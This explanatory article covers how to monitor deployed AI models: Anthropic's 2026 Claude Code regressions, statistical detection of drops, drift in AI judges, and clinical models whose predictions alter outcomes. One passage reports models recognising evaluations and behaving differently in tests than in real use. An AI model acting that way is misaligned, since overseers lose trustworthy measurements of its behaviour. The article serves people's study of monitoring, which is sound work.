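|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower reasoning effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower reasoning effort and lost reasoning |
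| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10–15 April | None |
| 16–19 April | Length limits |

This pattern would have misled anyone looking for a single cause. Restoring the reasoning effort on 7 April did not help people whose sessions were still losing their reasoning, so it could have looked like a failed fix. A test on 12 April would have found nothing wrong, and four days later the complaints had a new cause. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first had difficulty distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback.

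Anthropic's internal tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, concludes that the tests caught none of the three problems, which is too harsh in this respect. Anthropic had an accurate reading but misjudged how much the loss would matter to users. It made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the medium default, and the company reversed the change after more complaints.

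The bug that erased reasoning got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which never happens in a test that runs without a break. An experiment running only on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Once they began investigating, staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

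Anthropic believes the same bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected. Claude Code caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper. Removing reasoning changed the text, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the system had to process it again. A chart of failed cache lookups, with resumed sessions shown separately, might have exposed the bug without anyone having to judge an answer.

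The length limits had not lowered any score in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single low score among many tests can be due to chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Deleting the instruction had little downside, so Anthropic did not need to be very sure the drop was real.

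### Why the second decline was still hard to see

Anthropic announced new safeguards after both incidents.

| | After September 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | More sensitive tests, running continuously on the systems that serve customers | A broad set of tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes, including the effect of each line |
| Versions | | More staff use exactly the version that customers have |
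| Releases | Tests for unexpected characters | Waiting periods and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable |
| Investigation | Better tools for examining user reports while protecting privacy | A code-review tool that can examine more of the related software |

The 2025 remedies mainly targeted the servers, but the 2026 changes affected the product that connects users to the model. A test that sent questions directly to the API would not have included Claude Code's length limits or its handling of old sessions. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the API was working properly, but this ruled out only one part of the system. The company has not explained how far the continuous tests it promised in 2025 covered Claude Code.

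Using the public version more widely should help, but it might not have caught the lost reasoning, because the display change also hid that bug when staff tested the public version. To notice it, they would also have needed the right display settings and a session that had been idle for an hour. Automated review before release could have helped. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related software, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. One successful review after the fact does not show how often such a tool would catch other bugs or how many false alarms it would raise.

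Gradual release addresses changing conditions more directly. If everyone receives a change on the same day, the operator can compare the new version only with the past, when users may have had different tasks or read different news. Keeping half the users on the old version for a week lets the operator compare both under the same conditions. The week also has to include situations that take time to develop, such as sessions that people leave and resume.

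### Recording versions and routes

Each response needs a record of what produced it:

- the product version, system prompt and model version
- the reasoning effort and any experiments that were switched on
- the server group, type of hardware and software used to run the model
- the data sources and tools, and any other models that did part of the work
- the version of the AI judge that scored the response.

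Most of these fields can help narrow down a fault without anyone reading the conversation, so they are useful even where privacy rules restrict access to the text. Records of other models matter because an agent can delegate work to them. InfoQ reports that users found Claude Code giving tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in its most detailed logs. If a record named only the main model, operators could not tell its work from the work it delegated.

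Separate readings for each route can reveal a loss that disappears in the overall average. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest drop that a simple threshold can detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it is approximately

*δ* = (1.64 *σ*₀ + 0.84 *σ*₁) / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of scored tasks, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ measure how much individual results vary before and after the drop. If a share *p* of tasks succeeds, then *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

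Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. In a hypothetical example, Claude might complete 80% of test tasks normally and 60% when misrouted.

| Responses scored | Drop in the success rate | Tasks needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 percentage points | About 390,000 |
| All, with 16% misrouted | 3.2 percentage points | About 1,000 |
| Only those from the wrong servers | 20 percentage points | About 30 |

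At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 3,750 ordinary requests would include 30 that reached the wrong servers. If the record contained the server group, the operator would need roughly a hundredth as many requests as with the overall average.

Separate readings also create more opportunities for false alarms. If an operator checks 20 routes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the chance on each route to 0.25% brings that overall chance down to about 5%. Detecting the same 20-point drop then takes about 60 responses from the affected route instead of 30, still far fewer than detecting it in the overall average would take.

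A company that builds its product on another company's model can record its own prompts, tools and software version, but usually not which of the provider's servers answered. It can still send the model the same test tasks regularly and keep the scores by date. If the scores drop and its own components have not changed, the provider or the scoring is a likely cause.

### Testing what customers use

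Test requests should enter the system where real ones do, as in the end-to-end tests for plant alarms. For a coding agent, this means installing the public version on an ordinary account, giving it tasks with known answers, and comparing the results with those from a version known to work.

The two incidents suggest that the tests should include sessions that sit idle for more than an hour before the next message, and should cover both the default settings and the common alternatives. Because routing can be sticky, 100 test questions in one conversation might reach only one server, so the tester should start many separate conversations. The test account also should not receive internal experiments that customers do not have.

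These tests still cover only the tasks somebody chose. A prompt change could leave short coding exercises unaffected and make long repairs worse. Recorded outcomes from real work can reveal that kind of loss, but they often arrive late.

### User reports as a separate sensor

User reports were essential to finding both sets of faults. They cover tasks and settings that testers did not think of, but they are also a noisy sensor. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, and users complain after one in 1,000 normal sessions, perhaps because the task was too hard, and after one in 100 degraded sessions.

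| Share of sessions degraded | Complaints from normal sessions | Complaints from degraded sessions | Share of complaints due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8% | 99 | 8 | 7% |
| 16% | 84 | 160 | 66% |

Random variation alone would change the daily total by about ten, so an increase from 100 to 107 would not stand out, but an increase to 244 would. Anthropic had a similar experience in August 2025, when early complaints looked like normal variation and staff began a full investigation only as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

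Users can also complain more when the system has not changed. If a news story about declining quality makes everyone twice as likely to complain, complaints rise to 200 a day with no new fault. Separating complaints by route helps to distinguish publicity from a fault. Users do not know which servers handled their requests, so publicity should raise complaints on every route. In the example, 800 sessions a day reach the faulty servers. Those sessions would normally produce an average of 0.8 complaints a day, or 1.6 after the news story, but the fault produces eight. If nothing were wrong with the servers, the chance of eight or more complaints from those sessions in a day would be about two in a million without the publicity and about one in 4,000 with it.

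This comparison assumes that each route serves similar people and tasks. If one server group handles only long documents, its users may complain more because their tasks are harder. In that case, the operator should compare the group's complaint rate with the usual rate for the same kind of task.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that a system is working when the work is automated. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that people notice and correct poor answers when they work with Claude directly, but that an automated process may pass a bad result through several tasks before anyone sees it. Customers may also leave without complaining. In both cases, the lack of complaints is as weak a sign that nothing is wrong as the lack of phone calls after the Marshall rupture.

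Detailed reports are more informative than a count or a falling satisfaction score, because a user who keeps logs can show what changed. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but her findings fit the three causes well.

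An operator can treat user complaints as a reason to investigate without accepting each user's explanation. InfoQ cites reporting by Fortune that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response in 2026, which implied that nothing was wrong. When evaluations are normal but complaints are increasing, telling users that the tests have not reproduced the problem is more accurate than implying there isn't one, because the tests may be missing it.

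### How well tested the monitors are

Published research offers little guidance on which monitoring methods work in live systems. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic papers, company documents, blog posts and other sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. No source covered the whole system from data preparation to application, and most concentrated on the model's inputs and outputs. Evidence for systems that generate text came mainly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

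The review included only methods with some sign of use by practitioners, and many of the 45 are tools that companies already sell or use. The figures do not show that these tools fail, since companies may have evaluated some of them privately, but they do mean that a buyer often cannot look up how many real losses a monitor misses or how many of its alarms are false.

### Good readings during a real loss

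Monitors that rate the quality of a model's text can miss a severe loss of accuracy. Şenol tested three models in conversations of 100 turns. In one kind, the user reported deliveries to several warehouses and asked about the stock. Each question had an exact answer, so Şenol could compare accuracy with measures that do not require knowing it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over 30 conversations:

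| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability (repeated replies use similar wording) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency (repeated replies give the same answer) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (successive steps do not contradict each other) | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Stability rose while nearly all the accuracy disappeared. Consistency fell only after most of the accuracy was gone. Once a model has the wrong stock count, it can reason clearly from that count and give much the same wrong answer each time. All three text measures compare the model's words with more of its own words, which can contain the same mistake. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current stock or other data, accuracy in turns 21 to 100 was 0.65 instead of 0.09.

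Even a monitor with access to the correct answers needs data from more than one conversation. By the formula above, a window of 20 answers can detect a drop from 80% accuracy only if the drop is at least 24 percentage points. Combining six conversations reduces this minimum to about 10 points, and combining 18 reduces it to about 5. Repeated checks need stricter thresholds, which raise these minimums to 38, 15 and 9 points. In Şenol's experiment, accuracy also began to fall at the first turn, so the monitor had no period of normal accuracy to use as a baseline.

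The tasks were narrow and the models were small or old by current standards. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the hardest tasks were too easy for it. The size of the decline is therefore weak evidence about today's best models. The weakness of the text measures is more general, because any model can be consistently wrong.

If a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, a good evaluation score alone also cannot show whether it will behave as well in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Suspicion can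 also make a score too low. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six OpenAI models all did worse in a safety test than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed its score substantially. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test therefore helped to rank the models, but it gave a poor estimate of how often each would misbehave.

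## Telling a changed evaluator from a changed AI model

When an AI judge's scores fall, the model may have become worse, the judge may have changed, or the questions may have become harder. Operators can tell these causes apart by storing old prompts and answers and then changing one part of the measurement at a time. The test must also be sound, because an unsound test can mislead even if nobody has changed it, as a dispute in 2023 showed.

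### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated since the spring. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The researchers gave the March and June versions the same tasks, and the June version was much worse at recognising prime numbers. On 50 easy programming problems, a testing website accepted 52% of the March version's answers but only 10% of the June version's.

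The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the tests did not show a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the first test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions seemed to be guessing, and the June version's usual answer was wrong for every number in the first test. In the programming task, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which kept the website from running it.

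Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and tested the code again without the extra text.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (500 of each) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code accepted as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

The code itself had improved. The formatting marks were a small nuisance for a person copying the code into an editor, but they caused failures in a program that ran each answer automatically.

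The prime-number result still shows a large drop, but the new composite numbers were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes, neither below 30. Two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score 84%, the same as the March version. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that the March version could test whether a number was prime.

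However, the June version no longer worked through the problem in steps when the prompt asked it to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and described it as a change in behaviour, not in capability. Zou, one of the original researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

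The scoring rules were the same for both versions. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a fixed judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The programming test points to another exception. A bias against extra text did not cancel out there, because the amount of extra text had changed between versions.

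### Re-scoring and replay

Re-scoring means giving stored outputs to the current judge. The outputs haven't changed, so a shift in their average score, beyond random variation, must come from the judge. Replay means sending stored prompts to the current model and having one fixed judge score both the old and new answers. The prompts and the judge are the same for both sets, so a difference in scores must come from the model.

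Replay works even after a provider withdraws the original judge, because today's judge can score both sets of answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 AI judges on student essays and lost access to one partway through the study.

Suppose a model's live score falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The operator re-scores stored outputs that originally averaged 0.80, and the current judge gives them an average of 0.74.

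- Fall in the live score: 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08
- Fall on stored outputs, due to the judge: 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06
- Remainder: 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02

If the judge's scores shifted equally on both sets, the judge accounts for three-quarters of the fall. The remaining 0.02 could come from the model, harder questions or chance. Replaying the stored prompts through the current model helps to tell these apart. If its answers also score 0.74, the model has probably not changed and the live questions have become harder. If they score 0.72, the model has probably become slightly worse.

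The assumption of an equal shift often fails. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several AI judges score the same research proposals. They compared the shift on 48 anchors, chosen to include sound and flawed proposals, with the shift on a larger pool. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, scores became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The table applies the same ratios to the example.

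| Judge's shift on live answers | Fall due to the judge | What is left for the model or the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on stored outputs | 0.06 | A fall of 0.02 |
| About a third as large (as with Gemma) | 0.02 | A fall of 0.06 |
| About 1.6 times as large (as with GPT) | 0.10 | A rise of 0.02 |

The same four scores could therefore reflect either a substantial decline or a slight improvement. The new version of the Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Stored outputs give a better estimate of a judge's shift if they resemble the current live answers in quality and subject. If the old judge is still available, the operator can have both judges score today's answers and measure the shift directly.

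Replay also has to reproduce the conditions of the original request. A shopping assistant that looked up an order in March needs the March record, or its answer will differ for a harmless reason. The model's settings also matter. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour steadily worsened as the harmful share increased. A replay that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed most of that change.

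A second model can serve as a further control. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared simulated conversations with ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, using the same API model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging delusions outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets. A different team had run the August test, so the procedure might have differed. But results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same in both months, which makes a change in ChatGPT-5 the more likely explanation.

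Operators can also check cheaply whether a provider has changed a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply, looked for lasting shifts in the averages, and found more than 30 likely changes. At GPT-4.1 prices, the check costs about 14 cents a year per service, and it works just as well for a model used as a judge. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return these probabilities, and a shift does not show whether the answers have become better or worse.

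### How much scores vary when nothing has changed

A difference of 0.02 means little until the operator knows how much scores vary by chance. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Chen and colleagues had done something similar in 2023. They found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June) when they ran the same version twice.

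In the example, suppose each live average comes from 400 answers whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

0.3 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.021

The remaining 0.02 is no larger than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The judge's shift is much more certain because the operator can compare each stored output's new score with its earlier one. If these score changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√400 = 0.0075, and the shift of 0.06 is eight times as large.

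The judge adds some noise of its own. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on 200 answers per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. But in Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the model's varying answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

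Running a judge repeatedly reduces its random noise but not its consistent errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose the better of two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. The improvement was small because the model tended to make the same mistake each time. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be badly biased, for example towards whichever answer comes first.

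### Testing continuously without more false alarms

Chance variation is a bigger problem in live monitoring because the operator tests again whenever new scores arrive. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. That chance grows if the operator repeats the test after every reading and stops at the first alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such a repeated test on a rolling window of a judge's scores. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, which is about the chance of getting at least one false alarm from 27 independent tests.

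Operators can limit false alarms by testing less often and demanding stronger evidence. If an operator tests once a week at the 0.1% significance level, the chance of any false alarm in a year is about 5%. But a change that happens just after a test goes unnoticed for a week, and the stricter level misses more small changes.

Li's method allows a test after every reading. It starts with an anchor set, whose answers and human scores stay fixed. The current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and a program calculates the gap between the judge and the human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

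*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and *q* is its average gap. The program then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*)

The size of the bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier readings, and a cap keeps the total from becoming negative. A second total tracks bets that the judge has become more lenient.

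If the judge has not changed, *g* equals *q* on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bets are fair. Jean Ville (1939) proved that in such a game, the chance that the total ever reaches *M* is at most 1/*M*, no matter how often anyone checks it. For a single total, an alarm set at 10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever sounding falsely.

Li's first dataset has five quality scores, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the program bets in two directions on each, which gives ten totals. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, each total can have only a 1% chance of causing one, so the alarm threshold is 100.

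Suppose the original judge agrees with the human scores on average, so *q* is 0.5. A new judge scores 0.15 lower, so *g* averages 0.425. With *λ* at its maximum of 2, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.15, and the total passes 100 after 33 anchors. Real scores scatter around their average, which slows the growth. In Li's test of a judge whose scores fell by up to 0.15, the method typically took about 74 anchors to detect the change.

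### Deciding which one changed

A second program raises the main alarm when the quality of live answers appears to fall. A cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample. If the stronger judge becomes harsher, it can set off the main alarm even though the product is sound, possibly before there are enough anchor scores to detect the change in the judge. Li therefore makes the system wait for a set number of items after the main alarm before giving a verdict.

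| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm sounds | None |
| The anchor alarm sounds alone, before the main alarm, or within the waiting window after it | Judge |
| The main alarm sounds and the window ends without an anchor alarm | System |

The method works because changes to the product cannot affect the stored anchors. If the product gets worse and the judge stays the same, the method has at most a 10% chance of wrongly returning a "judge" verdict, however long the window.

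Li tested the method on two public datasets with human scores. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and was slightly more lenient. In another, the same model received stricter instructions, such as to choose the lower score when in doubt. These are the results with 200 anchors, one re-scored after every five items, and with a 300-item window for the stricter judge:

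| What changed | Verdict counted | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Judge replaced by a more lenient one | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge made stricter | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge made stricter and product worse | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Product worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The method detected the lenient update in all 60 runs, but every run used that same update and drew from the same 1,498 scored answers. The result shows that the method detects this update reliably, but doesn't establish that it would detect others. The main program also tests only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have caused it to attribute the change to the product. However, a judge that scores answers 0.05 higher can hide a real decline of 0.05.

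The stricter judge is a better test because it lowers the live scores. In the two conditions with a stricter judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs. With a window of only 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs, compared with 10 for the longer window. The longer window takes more time to fill but requires no extra human scores.

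With too few anchors, the method can mistake most changes in the judge for changes in the product. Li repeated the test with an artificial fall of 0.25 in the judge's scores, a 50-item window, and only 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 items. The main alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm, and the method returned a verdict of "system", meaning the product had changed, for 48 of 60 judge changes on HelpSteer2. It returned the same verdict in 40 of 60 runs with a real decline. If the two kinds of change were equally common, fewer than half of its "system" verdicts would be right.

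The method also missed many real declines, returning "none" in 17 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a worse product. This was a hard case because the decline affected only one topic and one quality score, and Li chose answers that the cheap judge still rated highly. For some scores, such as verbosity, the main program detected almost no declines in any topic. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product is sound.

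### When both have changed

When the judge became stricter and the product also became worse, Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict, and the method gave it in 113 of 120 runs across the two datasets. An operator who took that verdict to mean the product was fine would have dismissed a real loss in each of those runs. A longer window makes this mistake more likely. On HelpSteer2, the method gave "system", which would have sent somebody to look at the product, in 19 of 60 such runs with a 50-item window but in only seven with a 300-item window.

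Li justifies the rule by arguing that a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy, so the operator should suspend judgement about the product until somebody has recalibrated the judge. That is sound if the operator takes a verdict of "judge" to mean that nobody yet knows whether the product has changed. The analysts at Marshall mistakenly called a leak alarm false because the software behind it was unreliable. Simultaneous changes are also plausible, as when two harmful changes to Claude Code overlapped in the spring of 2026.

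After a "judge" verdict, the operator can still test the product by replaying stored prompts and having the new judge score the old and new answers together. A clearer display would report the status of the judge and the product separately, for example as "judge changed" and "product not yet checked".

### Changes that an average does not show

Li's anchor alarm responds only to the average gap. A judge that gave every anchor the old average score would leave that gap unchanged and would not set off the alarm, even though the judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

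Something close to this happened when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 in Zhang and Yang's tests. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. For a research group using the scores to select the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each calling for a different response.

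| What changed in the judge | What re-scoring shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scale moved | The average shifts but the order stays much the same | Adjust the scores |
| It weighs qualities differently | Answers change places more than they do when one version scores them twice | Re-score old answers with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| It stopped distinguishing answers | Most answers get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

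They estimate that about 200 calls to the judge are enough to tell these apart if the anchors include good, average and poor answers. They set the limits for each category after seeing much of their data, so the categories need more testing on new judges. The same Mistral update did not cause this collapse when the judge scored code, so operators need anchors from their own subject.

Correlation with human scores can also miss a shift. Sunkavalli's judges scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. All five version updates in the study shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points, two upwards and three downwards. If the largest shift had come between two school years, a school comparing essays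 from those years would have seen scores fall steeply even though the writing had not got worse.

### What human scores add and what they cost

Operators can detect that a judge's average has moved without human scores, by comparing its new scores with its own earlier scores of the same answers. An anchor's human score is fixed, so when the judge lowers its score by 0.1, the gap between judge and human also changes by exactly 0.1. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 essays this way detected four of the five updates with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays to detect.

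An operator cannot assume that the new judge is better and needs human scores to decide whether it is. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between successive judges and found a clear improvement in only two. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found that newer models were not consistently better at judging search results.

The operator can also use human scores to correct a shifted scale. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, Sunkavalli removed the false 133-point decline almost completely. This correction fixes the average but leaves errors in individual scores. For one harsh judge, it reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but another 16% wrongly passed.

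Anchors can become outdated. If a shop changes its refund policy, an answer that people scored highly last year may now be wrong. A new judge that applies the current policy will give scores that differ from the old human ones. Li's method will correctly detect a change but won't show that the outdated anchors caused it. Li recommends re-labelling the anchors periodically. To keep the record continuous, the operator can have the same judge score the old and new anchor sets together before retiring the old one.

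A fixed anchor set also misses the opposite case, in which the judge stays the same but the live requests change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can stop agreeing with people simply because the cases it scores are of new kinds. A judge that scores English complaints well may score Portuguese ones badly, and a set of old English anchors would not reveal the problem.

Finding this kind of error requires fresh human scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service where people review about 300 new items every week, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalogue. If the LLM judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below a typical reviewer's, staff revise its instructions and check the new version before using it.

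The weekly sample takes far more reviewing time than a fixed set. At three minutes per item, one person would spend ten hours once on 200 anchors, but 15 hours every week on 300 fresh items. Having several reviewers score each item multiplies both figures. Li's experiments used existing human scores, so the published cost covers only the AI judges, and is about 64% of the cost of having the strong judge score every item. An operator with little money for labelling could keep a fixed anchor set to detect changes in the judge and review a smaller fresh sample, concentrating on new topics and answers near the pass mark.

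## Judging a deployed model when outcomes arrive late or are altered by its use

Nobody can score a hospital model's prediction that a patient will deteriorate until the patient gets worse or recovers. In the meantime, staff act on the prediction, and if they prevent the deterioration, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record.

### Late and missing outcomes

The delay depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts a need for intensive care within two days, staff can score each prediction two days later. If it predicts a hospital admission or death within 90 days and runs every week, staff receive 12 more sets of predictions before they can fully score the first.

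Some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose a model predicts kidney injury, which only a blood test can confirm. It leaves 900 patients unflagged, and clinicians test 100 of them and find ten cases. If the 800 untested patients are all healthy, the model missed ten cases. If they resemble the tested patients, it missed 90. The true number is probably in between, because clinicians tend to test patients who look ill. Testing a random 100 of the 800 would narrow the range. If two of them had kidney injury, the model would have missed an estimated 26 cases, though an estimate based on two cases is rough.

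Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same problem in diagnostic testing, where a test result can affect whether a patient has the biopsy that would confirm it. Moving a model to another hospital adds a second distortion because the patients differ. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) finds that correcting only for this difference, or only for selective testing, can misstate a model's performance when both are present.

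### When success looks like failure

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 40 would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent 20 of these cases. The last column shows a model that has actually worsened, with a treatment that has no effect.

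| | Nobody treated | Staff prevent 20 cases | Worse model, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Recorded share of correct flags | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded hit rate | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The share of correct flags (the positive predictive value) is 20% in both of the last two columns. A hospital that switched off the model because of this low figure might stop preventing 20 cases per 1,000 patients. Outcomes among unflagged patients are a better guide, because the number who deteriorate doubles only when the model gets worse. This comparison works if the hospital's patients are similar to those it admitted before and staff have not changed how they treat the unflagged ones.

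Retraining the model on the recorded outcomes can turn the apparent failure into a real one. The new model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like these. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them, and 40 would deteriorate again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, warns of this underestimation and of models that swing back and forth as operators keep retraining them. One model can also distort the data for another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which models impaired their own performance and each other's.

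Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Many hospitals count a transfer to intensive care as a deterioration, and a doctor who sees a flag may transfer a patient who would have been fine on the ward. If that happened to ten of the 100 flagged patients and treatment prevented no deteriorations, the recorded share of correct flags would rise from 40% to 50%.

Both effects complicate comparisons between alarms in live use. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that 60% of a new model's red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2, an established warning score that caught more of the patients who deteriorated. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size may depend on how staff responded to each alert.

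### Monitoring a model that changes its own outcomes

The simplest remedy is to judge the model only on patients whom staff did not treat, since treatment cannot have altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses this approach. The approach's weakness is that staff choose whom to treat. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients have severe symptoms and a 60% risk, and the other half have moderate symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff treat 40 of the severe patients and ten of the moderate ones.

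- Untreated severe patients: 10, of whom 6 deteriorate
- Untreated moderate patients: 40, of whom 8 deteriorate
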